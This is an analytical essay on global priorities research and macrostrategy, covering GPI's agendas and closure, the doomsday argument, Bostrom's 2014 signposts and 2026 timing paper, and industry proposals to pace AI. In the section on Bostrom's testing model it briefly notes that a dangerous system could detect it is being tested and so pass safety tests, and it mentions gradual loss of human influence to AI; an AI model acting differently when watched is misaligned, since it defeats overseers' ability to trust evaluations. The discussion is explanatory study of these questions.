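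In 2024 GPI replaced its joint agenda with separate ones for philosophy, economics and psychology, as *New Global Priorities Institute research agendas* describes. The philosophers wrote that they did not collectively advocate any view and disagreed among themselves about basic premises. Bostrom had proposed Maxipok as a rule of thumb, but GPI's agenda treats the importance of preventing extinction as an open question. The agenda also no longer uses "the longtermism paradigm" as a heading for work on the future, because longtermism is the name of a specific view.

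### The doomsday argument

FHI's researchers tried to find out how long humanity is likely to last, mostly by studying particular dangers. The doomsday argument is an attempt to infer something about this from our position in history.

Suppose that 100 billion people have been born so far, and that only two futures are possible. In the short one, 200 billion people will ever live, and in the long one, 200 trillion. You consider them equally likely. Now think of yourself as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. The chance of being exactly the 100-billionth person is 1 in 200 billion if the future is short and 1 in 200 trillion if it is long. Your place in the sequence therefore favours the short future by 1,000 to 1, and its probability rises from 50% to

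1,000 / 1,001 = 99.9%.

If this reasoning is sound, it is a crucial consideration for anyone who wants to improve the long future. It lowers the probability of such a future from 50% to 0.1%, which divides the expected value of improving it by about 500.

An opposing argument starts from the fact that you exist at all. A history with 1,000 times as many people has 1,000 times as many chances to include you, so your existence favours the long future by 1,000 to 1. The two effects cancel exactly, and the probability returns to 50%. But the same reasoning favours any theory on which more people exist, even if the other evidence for it is weak.

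GPI's agenda treats this as a question about evidence. It asks whether our early place in history makes a long future less likely, whether our existence makes it more likely, and how people should use "self-locating" information (information about who and where they are) in general. An expert in probability can work on these questions without knowing anything about pandemics or AI, and a journal's referees can check the reasoning. However, a donor would still need someone to combine the answers with evidence about actual dangers.

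The subject was already respectable before GPI. Bostrom published an article on the doomsday argument in *Mind*, a leading philosophy journal, in 1999, six years before FHI existed. GPI still lists its two papers with "doomsday" in the title, by Andreas Mogensen and Teruji Thomas, as working papers.

### How fast AI should advance

Bostrom informally weighed several considerations and favoured AI arriving somewhat later. GPI's agenda lists the same problem as an open question, namely how fast people should aim to develop advanced AI. The question covers whether to pause, now or later, and whether to speed up safety work relative to work that makes AI more capable.

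Economists can model part of this question. In the GPI working paper "Existential Risk and Growth", Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner accept that faster technological progress may temporarily raise the yearly risk of catastrophe. They argue that it still typically lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, partly because people spend less time at each dangerous level of technology.

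Some invented numbers show how both can be true. Suppose that humanity has to pass through a dangerous stage lasting 100 years, with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year. The total risk is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5%.

If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years. Even if the yearly risk rises by half, to 0.15%, the total falls to

1 − 0.9985⁵⁰ = 7.2%.

In this example, faster progress is safer unless it roughly doubles the yearly risk. Bostrom feared something like that for AI, and the model does not show whether he was right. But it narrows a general disagreement about progress to the question of how much danger comes from speed itself, which is easier to investigate than another step on a deliberation ladder.

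### Output and closure

The Global Priorities Institute's *History of GPI* lists five books and many papers by its staff, affiliates and outside contributors. Of the 40 works about future generations, 19 are published or forthcoming in journals, 7 are chapters in edited books, and 14 are working papers or technical reports.

GPI put as much effort into recruiting academics as into its own research. It held 20 workshops, two series of memorial lectures and a summer fellowship for early-career researchers. *Updates from the Global Priorities Institute and how to get involved* also describes doctoral scholarships that GPI paid for. Its predoctoral programme gave aspiring economists a research job before their doctorates, and its alumni went on to 14 places at universities including Berkeley, Stanford, Chicago, MIT and Zurich. This is good evidence that GPI could attract talented people, but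 not that they continued to work on global priorities.

GPI closed at the end of July 2025, and its history gives no reason. Eight months earlier, its philosophers had written that they expected the AI part of their agenda to grow, so they were probably not planning to close at that point. Money had been available at least for a time, since Open Philanthropy made two more grants for running costs after its support of February 2023, worth about £2.4 million. GPI lasted seven years and FHI nineteen, even though GPI was the more conventional institute and FHI's former staff blamed their own closure partly on friction with the university.

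### Proof, speed and influence

One puzzle shows how standards of proof differed. Bostrom presented Pascal's mugging in 2009 as a three-page story in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon persuades the philosopher Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an astronomical reward. In 2024 Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas published "A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values", which is on GPI's list and gives a general result about the same problem.

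Their argument works roughly as follows. Suppose that you are certain to save one life. Somebody offers to multiply the number of lives by ten if you accept a chance of success 1% lower than before, and then repeats the offer. After 1,000 trades, the chance that you save anyone is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.00004, or about 1 in 23,000,

and more trades could make it as small as you like. If you accept every trade, you give up a sure thing for a minuscule chance of an enormous gain. If you stop at some point, you turn down a huge gain to avoid a slightly greater risk. The only other way out is to hold that every trade is an improvement, but that the final gamble is still no better than the sure thing. Every theory of how to value risky options has to accept one of these unattractive results.

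FHI's researchers rarely proved anything so general, and Bostrom could publish the vulnerable world hypothesis without giving it a probability. The proof is more reliable than such work, but it shows only that everyone must accept some unattractive result. It doesn't help a donor decide which one to accept, and it leaves open whether work on existential risk is worth funding.

Academic publication also took a long time. William MacAskill questioned the hinge of history hypothesis in 2019, but his argument didn't come out as a book chapter until 2022, and Mogensen's reply followed in a journal in 2024. *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a 2021 working paper, became a book chapter in 2025. Working papers let readers see the arguments sooner, but authors who needed publications to get a job still had to wait.

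The delay mattered most for AI, which GPI's own philosophers thought might soon transform the world. FHI had technical AI safety researchers from 2011, whereas all 13 works that GPI lists under philosophy and risks from AI date from 2023 or later. In April 2023, Vivalt wrote that her colleagues were looking into whether they could contribute anything useful on AI, and GPI's agenda of November 2024 still described it as a new focus area. GPI had some excuse, since FHI was studying AI in the same faculty for most of GPI's existence.

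GPI allowed more speculation than its conventional style suggests. Its research agenda covers whether we live in a simulation, infinite value, and cooperation with agents too distant to ever affect us. It also asks whether anyone should take such "outlandish" positions seriously in practice, and whether some should be dismissed outright. But most of these topics are in the last part of the agenda, which states that most issues there are not specific research priorities. The agenda also has no programme like Eric Drexler's studies of unbuilt machines or Anders Sandberg's work on the physical limits of civilisation. Those projects needed engineers and physicists, whom GPI did not employ as a group.

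The evidence of influence on governments is stronger for FHI than for GPI. After Toby Ord wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, the office of the UN Secretary-General invited him to advise it. 80,000 Hours reports that he contributed to a major UN report that called for AI regulation, new international institutions for existential risk and a laboratory to monitor long-term issues. GPI's researchers helped write a submission to a UN body on AI governance in 2024. Neither case shows that the advice changed a government's decision.

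### The price of academic legitimacy

The best reason to work through universities and journals is that macrostrategists can rarely check their conclusions against events, so criticism is their main protection against error. Journals provide critics who have no stake in the conclusion. Sceptics can also build careers by publishing in them. David Thorstad, who was on GPI's staff, disputed the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, and his papers appeared in two of the most respected journals in moral and political philosophy. Open Philanthropy, which spent heavily on reducing existential risk, was therefore funding an institute that published some of the best arguments against that cause. Journal papers also remain available after an institute closes.

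Well-known academics outside GPI also contributed. In 2024 Charles Jones, a Stanford economist and GPI affiliate, published a paper on AI, growth and existential risk in a journal of the American Economic Association, which brought the topic to readers most of whom would not have looked for it on an effective altruist website.

Journals tend to publish precise answers to questions their readers already recognise. A crucial consideration may not fit any existing debate, or may combine findings from several fields. Each finding could make a good paper, but no journal's editors are responsible for noticing what the findings imply together. Having a separate agenda for each discipline makes this problem worse, although GPI tried to reduce it with frequent cross-references between its agendas.

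Career incentives add to the problem. Vivalt acknowledged that academia is notoriously competitive and promised more mentoring, but a mentor cannot make a journal accept a paper on an unfamiliar question. 80,000 Hours guesses, without comparing results, that academia is usually not the most effective place for macrostrategy, because researchers there lack the feedback and routes to influence that a dedicated organisation can provide.

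A critic would need examples of questions that GPI's researchers dropped because no journal would take them to show that the academic approach filtered out the most consequential questions. A list of publications cannot supply these examples because it contains only finished work. The record shows that GPI was slow to work on AI and left out questions that depend on engineering, but not that strangeness alone was enough to exclude an idea.

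### Where the work went

The most direct successor is the Global Priorities Research Group at the London School of Economics (LSE). Its leader is Mogensen, who became GPI's assistant director in 2019, according to the University of Oxford's *Andreas Mogensen*. The group was new in autumn 2026, when it advertised for two postdoctoral researchers, ideally to start in September 2027. LSE's *Research Officers for the Global Priorities Research Group (GPRG)* lists four years of funding and a starting salary of £43,000 to £50,000 for each post, but does not name the funder. At those rates, the two salaries would total about £350,000 to £400,000 over four years, so the group is a much smaller operation than GPI.

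The group has kept GPI's academic standards. Job candidates need the potential to publish in top philosophy journals or with leading book publishers, and those hired will spend at least half their time on the group's agenda. Knowledge of transformative AI is desirable but not essential. LSE describes the subject as ethical prioritisation, meant to help people and institutions decide how to allocate resources. The group's first workshop is due on 16 and 17 December 2026. Its speakers include Greaves and Christian Tarsney, both formerly at GPI, and its topics include AI and how to weigh effects on different kinds of minds, as listed in PhilEvents' *1st London Workshop on Global Priorities Research*.

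More speculative work has mostly moved outside universities. Bostrom continues his at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, where he has written a paper on how humanity should create AI if powerful beings already exist elsewhere in the cosmos. MacAskill publishes through Forethought, which 80,000 Hours considers the clearest example of an organisation focused on AI macrostrategy.

80,000 Hours names ten other places where people might do such research. The AI Futures Project writes detailed forecasts of how AI could develop, and ACS Research studies how people could gradually lose influence to AI systems without a sudden takeover. The Center on Long-Term Risk works on what it calls strategic readiness. Redwood Research mainly tries to control and align AI systems, but its staff also publish on broader strategy. Rethink Priorities has one team close to traditional global priorities research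 and a newer one for AI strategy. The list also includes three grantmakers (Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and Macroscopic Ventures) and teams at the Future of Life Institute and the Foresight Institute.

These organisations can react to events faster than a university can, and some have money to act on their conclusions. But a hostile referee may never review a grantmaker's internal analysis. FHI and GPI belonged to the same faculty for six years, so researchers with speculative ideas could get careful criticism from colleagues nearby. Their successors have to arrange such criticism between separate employers.

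### Whether there is a discipline

By the usual tests, macrostrategy is not yet a discipline, and global priorities research is at most a small specialism within philosophy and economics.

A discipline normally has an agreed name, but 80,000 Hours says this work has none, and that many organisations on its list would not call what they do macrostrategy. The LSE group uses "global priorities" in its title and "ethical prioritisation" in its description. A student who looks for courses or papers under one of these names will miss work that goes by another.

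Global priorities researchers share a question more than a method. At the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), philosophers proved theorems about risk, economists built growth models, and psychologists ran studies of moral judgment. GPI's *Psychology and Behavioral Science Research Agenda* (2024) begins with what people value and how to encourage values that help improve the world. Each group's work met the standards of its own field, but few people could check all three. The Future of Humanity Institute's rough models and studies of possible machines belonged to none of these traditions.

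None of the journals on GPI's list is devoted to global priorities research. This is a weak objection by itself, since many young fields publish in other fields' journals, but it means that referees judge a paper as philosophy or as economics and may not ask whether it would change anyone's priorities.

Global priorities research is strongest at producing results that build on earlier work. In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Institute that pioneered AI existential risk research shuts down*, FHI claimed to have helped start several ideas, including moral uncertainty. MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Ord went on to write a book on moral uncertainty, which Oxford University Press published in 2020. Psychologists at GPI studied how people make unilateral decisions, the behaviour behind FHI's unilateralist's curse. Greaves, Mogensen and others have built a literature on cluelessness in which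 later authors correct earlier ones. So far, this research has produced better arguments and more precise puzzles rather than agreed answers. GPI's final agenda still lists as open most of the questions a donor would want to settle first, including whether to prioritise preventing extinction over other ways of improving the future.

Macrostrategy in Bostrom's narrower sense has made less cumulative progress. Researchers still use concepts such as existential risk, but they have no accepted way to decide the order in which technologies should arrive.

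Training has become scarcer since the two institutes closed. The remaining routes include a Forethought stream within MATS, the AI safety training programme. 80,000 Hours says macrostrategy jobs outside academia have no essential prerequisites, and recommends traits such as creativity, good judgment about which questions matter, and a willingness to work without clear feedback. Physicists and economists need these traits too, but they must also master an agreed body of knowledge.

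There are also very few posts. According to 80,000 Hours, AI-related macrostrategy probably employs only dozens of people, in small and very selective organisations. FHI produced important ideas with about 40 staff at its largest, but a discipline needs lasting jobs to survive the departure of its founders and the loss of a funder. If both LSE researchers start in September 2027, the money for their posts will run out in 2031.

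## Whether the concept has been usable in practice

An idea can be well defined and still be of little help to people who have to decide something. Four questions test whether people can use the concept of a crucial consideration:

- Can people recognise a crucial consideration when it appears?
- Do informed people agree on which way it points?
- Does it change what anyone does?
- Does the change last?

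All four measure usefulness, and a false argument could do well on them, so someone still has to judge separately whether the argument is right.

### Bostrom's list of 2014

The best test of whether the concept has been usable in practice would use a list that someone wrote down in advance. In his 2014 talk, Bostrom went through his twelve signposts and gave his tentative view on whether a utilitarian should want more or less of each.

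| Quantity | His preference | Reason or doubt he gave in the talk |
|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware | Slower progress | Less time to prepare for AI, and less skill needed to build it |
| Whole brain emulation (running a copy of a brain on a computer) | Probably less funding | "Complicated reasons", on which his colleagues disagreed |
| Biological enhancement of human thinking | Faster progress | None |
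| AI | A little slower | More time to prepare |
| Lead of the front-runner in AI | Longer, ideally many years | The leader could slow down near the end to add safety measures |
| Solutions to the AI control problem (keeping a very capable AI to its makers' intentions) | Faster progress | The great need for preparation |
| Effective altruism movement | Faster growth | Looked "robustly good" |
| International peace and cooperation | More | Less danger of war with powerful technology |
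| Synthetic biology | Probably slower | Possible existential risks, though it might help to enhance human thinking |
| Nanotechnology | Slower | New weapons, and superintelligence should come first |
| Economic growth | Unknown | People who had thought hard about it disagreed |
| Preventing small and medium catastrophes | Unknown | Small disasters can lead to better safeguards, and a civilisation that recovered from collapse might be more careful or less |

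The list gives mixed evidence on whether people can recognise a crucial consideration. Some entries depend on an argument that would surprise most officials, who normally favour faster computers and more economic growth. Others, such as peace, need no special argument. The list doesn't separate the two kinds, and where Bostrom gave no reason for an entry, others have no reasoning to check.

In 2014, Bostrom's own research group was already divided on brain emulation, and he had no settled view on economic growth, which affects almost every other entry. Later events provide some evidence about four of the signs.

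### Effective altruism after FTX

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, with billions of dollars of customers' money missing. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of effective altruism's largest donors and had gone into finance to give his earnings away. A year later, a jury in New York convicted him of fraud. Charities lost money they had counted on, and the movement's reputation suffered.

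Bostrom was too confident in calling the movement's growth "robustly good". The growth that brought in more money also made many projects depend on one man. Any experienced fundraiser knows that danger, and seeing it required no deep new argument. Still, one disaster does not prove that the growth did more harm than good, because the movement also directs large sums to malaria nets, farm animal welfare and AI safety.

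Whether a larger effective altruism movement is good or bad also depends on another entry in the table, the speed of AI progress. Some people who cared about effective altruism went on to found AI companies. If slower AI progress would be better, a larger movement is less valuable to the extent that its members speed AI up. Bostrom's list treats each quantity separately, so it doesn't show such links.

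### The front-runner's lead

Bostrom still accepts the argument for a long lead. In his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, he considers it relatively attractive for a front-runner to use up its lead on extra precautions. This requires no new regulator, and the resulting pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he also says that it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months long.

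In the same paper, Bostrom expects safety research to advance very quickly for some weeks or months once researchers can study a finished system, and then fairly quickly for about another year. A lead of a few months would cover the initial burst but not the year after it.

Nobody found a good way to lengthen the lead. Helping the leading developer go faster would bring AI sooner, which conflicts with Bostrom's preference for a slower arrival. *We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy*, a 2023 online essay, describes this conflict. Speeding up the developers with the best values might make a good outcome more likely, but it would also intensify the race and leave less time to solve the technical problems. Whether a longer lead helps also depends on who is in front, since a long lead for a reckless company could be worse than a close race.

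### The growth of alignment research

Work on the control problem, now usually called alignment research, has grown as Bostrom hoped. The 2023 essay estimated that hundreds of people were doing it, and Coefficient Giving's grants for technical AI safety more than tripled between 2024 and 2025. Bostrom is nevertheless disappointed, writing on his website that people could have used the years since *Superintelligence* to prepare but mostly spent them "on the couch munching potato chips".

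A field can grow quickly and still fall behind AI progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 researchers expect to have 20 years before superintelligence arrives, which gives them 6,000 person-years of work. If the field grows to 1,200 people but the remaining time shrinks to five years, the total is still 6,000.

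Fewer people dispute this sign than any of the other three. The main doubt is about side effects. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, which attracts more money to AI development. Some alignment research may therefore have reduced the time available for the rest of that research.

### Proposals to pace AI

1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. They included the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories think AI may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They note that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing the whole field.

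The heads of two companies went further on 30 November, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. These limits could rise as confidence in safety grows. Anthropic is also moving over 100 staff to safety work, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

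This is only weak evidence that the signatories have come to agree with Bostrom, because someone can want the option of slowing down later without believing that slower is better now. Their main reason is how close companies are to automating research, so recent events probably persuaded many of them more than a philosopher's argument did. Altman knew the argument for caution and had called *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the topic, but he still co-founded OpenAI the year after the book came out.

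There is also no agreed way to measure the pace. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that OpenAI will discover how difficult pacing is even before it tries to get every other developer to agree. The companies made their commitments too recently to show whether they would keep them if a rival pulled ahead.

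Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, and argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. If so, "slower" is too coarse a signpost, because six weeks spent protecting a model from theft may do far more good than six weeks of waiting.

### Whether Bostrom has changed his mind

Bostrom's 2026 paper seems to reverse his view on the speed of AI, because it favours moving quickly to advanced AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. The statistician Olle Häggström had suggested that Bostrom's earlier book *Superintelligence* might turn out to be the most important alarm bell since *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book on pesticides. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the new paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent.

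But the paper considers only the interests of people alive today. In reply to critics online, Bostrom wrote that he would not endorse this standpoint all things considered, though it might deserve a voice in a moral parliament. One critic objected that even people alive today want more than long and healthy lives, because they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end.

The standpoint makes an enormous difference. The paper's simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. If *x* is the chance that developing it immediately kills everyone, going ahead lengthens their expected lives as long as

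(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 97%.

The same figures show how much delay is worthwhile. Suppose that waiting would cut the risk from 10% to 9%. About one person in 40 dies during each year of waiting. If *s* is the share of people still alive at the end of the delay, they break even when

40 × (1 − *s*) + 0.91 × 1,400 × *s* = 0.90 × 1,400,

which gives *s* = 98.9%. That corresponds to a delay of about five and a half months. For somebody who counts a billion years of future generations, the equation from *Astronomical Waste* gives about 11 million years for the same reduction in risk.

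The two standpoints disagree mostly about long delays and can still agree on short pauses. By the first calculation, a six-week delay for everyone benefits existing people if it lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point.

The paper therefore does not reverse the sign Bostrom gave in 2014, which was for a utilitarian who also counts future people. His warning about hardware progress during a pause does not reverse the sign for hardware either. The paper does make the question more precise by distinguishing the time before advanced AI exists from a pause just before its deployment.

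### Wrong signs and signs that nobody could use

A signpost may seem to have failed either because its sign was wrong, so people who followed it did harm, or because its sign was right but nobody had the power to act on it. In 2014 Bostrom suggested isolating the sign by asking whether we would want more of something if we could get it without giving anything up.

A longer lead for a careful developer would still be welcome if it required no tradeoffs, so its positive sign was probably right but of little use. More alignment research would also be welcome, and funders could and did act on that. For effective altruism, the sign depends on the kind of growth, since a larger movement with better control over its donors would be worth more than the one that relied on Bankman-Fried. People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about the sign of faster AI progress if they count different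 people's interests.

More analysis might correct a mistaken judgment about whether an action helps or harms, but it does little when the judgment is already right and nobody can act on it. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* are asking for the means to act.

### A classification of research

A shared procedure might help if individual researchers cannot reliably recognise crucial considerations. Rozendal and colleagues proposed one in an EA Forum post written for Convergence, a new organisation for research on existential risk strategy. They divide research into three levels. Values research is about what to aim for, strategy research is about how best to achieve a high-level goal, and tactics research is about how to carry out a plan. Two other kinds of work support these levels, one by supplying facts and the other by improving methods.

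Their example is news of a better way to write genes. A researcher needs a strategy to work out which risks this affects and how to respond. Their rule of thumb is to do research at the highest level that is most sensitive to new information. They concluded that people working on existential risk should do more strategy research, because the field had roughly agreed on its goal but not on how to reach it.

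The first half of that diagnosis is now less secure. MacAskill has since argued that improving humanity's future should be about as high a priority as ensuring its survival, which reopens the question of what the goal should be.

The rule is also hard to apply. Rozendal and colleagues expect each level of research to follow an S-shaped curve, with progress slow at first, rapid in the middle and slow again at the end. Slow progress looks the same at both ends, so researchers who find little may be laying the foundations of a new field, or they may have used up the questions that anyone can answer.

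In the comments on the post, a reader called Max said he believed that many crucial considerations remain, but that this kind of research had nearly exhausted the ones it could reliably find. He invited Convergence to disprove this by producing valuable results within a few years. David Kristoffersson, who co-wrote the post, hoped to do so but warned that foundational work might need time. Neither specified what would count as a valuable result, so it is unclear how the challenge could be settled.

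The post gives people a vocabulary, and a reason to fund more strategy research, including the authors' own. It cites as past successes the realisations that AI and synthetic biology might be existential risks. It does not use the classification to find a new crucial consideration or to choose between two real projects.

### The call for complete models

*We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy* makes a different complaint, that researchers had estimated separate quantities, such as when advanced AI will arrive and how hard it will be to align, but few were trying to combine these estimates into a model that could guide action. The essay's guess is that fewer than 20 people were mainly doing this. The estimates need to be combined because the quantities interact. For instance, a research plan that needs 15 years is useless if advanced AI arrives in 10.

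The essay contains no such model, but it does make claims that others can check. One is that only a handful of companies could plausibly build human-level AI, with one of five groups expected to succeed: DeepMind, Google Brain, Meta's laboratory FAIR, Anthropic or OpenAI. The companies behind all five are still developing frontier AI. Another is that China was increasingly unlikely to get there before the United States. That claim is less secure, since Bostrom's 2026 paper discusses what to do if American and Chinese projects are neck and neck.

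The author changed one input soon after publication, when a commenter asked how quickly AI would advance near the end. The author at first allowed a year or two between fairly ordinary systems and AI that controls the world, but on reflection changed this to a median of about three and a half years, with a range from six months to 15 years. A plan that suits one end of that range could be disastrous at the other.

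Some later work comes closer to the essay's goal. 80,000 Hours lists a post by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that sets out strategies for different levels of political will. It also lists the scenarios of the AI Futures Project, which updated its model in December 2025. Bostrom's 2026 paper combines the initial risk, the speed of safety work, death rates and people's attitudes to risk. The best advice ranges from launching at once to never launching, depending on these inputs, and nobody can yet measure the most important of them.

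One version of Bostrom's model deals with this ignorance by recommending a policy instead of a date. A developer starts by thinking that a system's risk of causing catastrophe is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which averages 50%. The developer then runs safety tests, and the system's chance of failing each test equals its true risk. If we ignore the safety work done between tests, passing the first test lowers the average risk to about 20%, and passing the first three lowers it to about 9%. Failing the first test raises it to about 80%.

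Here the developer knows in advance which results should change the decision, so they are easy to recognize. However, the method cannot include an argument that nobody has thought of, and a pass means much less if a dangerous system can detect that it is being tested.

### Influence without feedback

Even without a reliable procedure, this research may have influenced what people work on. 80,000 Hours credits it with drawing attention to AI welfare, future generations and wild animals. The organization also says macrostrategy is partly why people now work on AI risks beyond misalignment, the original worry that AI would pursue the wrong aims. Some try to prevent people from using AI to engineer pandemics, and others try to measure how far AI is displacing human control over society.

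These examples are evidence that such arguments can change decisions, although AI's rapid progress would probably have prompted some of the same work. They are weaker evidence that the changes were improvements. 80,000 Hours says that covering more risks feels "robustly valuable" because it prepares people for more possible futures. Bostrom also used the word "robustly" about the growth of effective altruism, eight years before FTX collapsed. When only a few dozen people do the research, covering more risks also means that each risk gets less attention.

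80,000 Hours acknowledges that much of the research concerns AI systems and political conditions that do not exist yet, so it is hard to check whether the conclusions match reality. It also says that researchers may struggle to reach decision makers. It suggests that people consider trying a job in AI governance or technical AI safety first, partly because the feedback is better. People can still see that a topic has become popular, which is evidence of influence, but without feedback nobody can tell whether the change in priorities was useful or a fashionable mistake.

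### The failures that nobody remembers

A list of past successes makes the concept look more reliable than it is, because people are more likely to remember the arguments that were right. Suppose that researchers propose 100 supposedly crucial considerations and that only 10 are right. Years later, writers recall eight of the right ones and two of the wrong ones. Judging by their list, a reader would think such arguments are right 80% of the time, when the true figure is 10%.

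The guide by 80,000 Hours puts its examples of success in the main text and its one clear failure, the fear of overpopulation, in a footnote. That fear did well on three of the four tests and lacked only agreement. Many people recognised it as important, governments acted on it, and China kept its one-child policy for about 35 years. But the economist Julian Simon disputed Paul Ehrlich's predictions and in 1990 won a bet with him about whether five metals would become scarcer and more expensive. Disagreement may therefore be the most useful warning sign, although informed people also disagree about many arguments that turn out to be right.

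The record also omits arguments that were correct but persuaded nobody. These omissions would make the past look less successful than it was, so the record is biased in both directions.

One way to reduce the problem is to start from a list made before the results were known. Bostrom's 2014 slides list 15 topics that might still hide crucial considerations or components. By a generous count, three have visibly affected what people do. Anthropic has a research programme on the welfare of AI systems, which covers much the same ground as Bostrom's question about the moral status of processes inside them. Some effective altruists take insects more seriously. Information hazards have also become a practical concern, and Rozendal and colleagues advise researchers to share their strategic ideas unless doing so would create one.

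Most of the other topics, such as baby universes, infinite value and whether we live in a simulation, have had no comparable effect on anyone's priorities. In the talk, Bostrom described his list as running roughly from the abstract and powerful to the specific and understandable. Insects and AI processes, two of the three successes, came last, at the most concrete end. Twelve years is a short time for philosophy, and an abstract topic may still prove important. But when Bostrom wrote about the timing of superintelligence in 2026, he set aside at least six of the 15 topics, including aliens, simulations and infinite ethics. He still considered them relevant and important, but found them harder to analyze.
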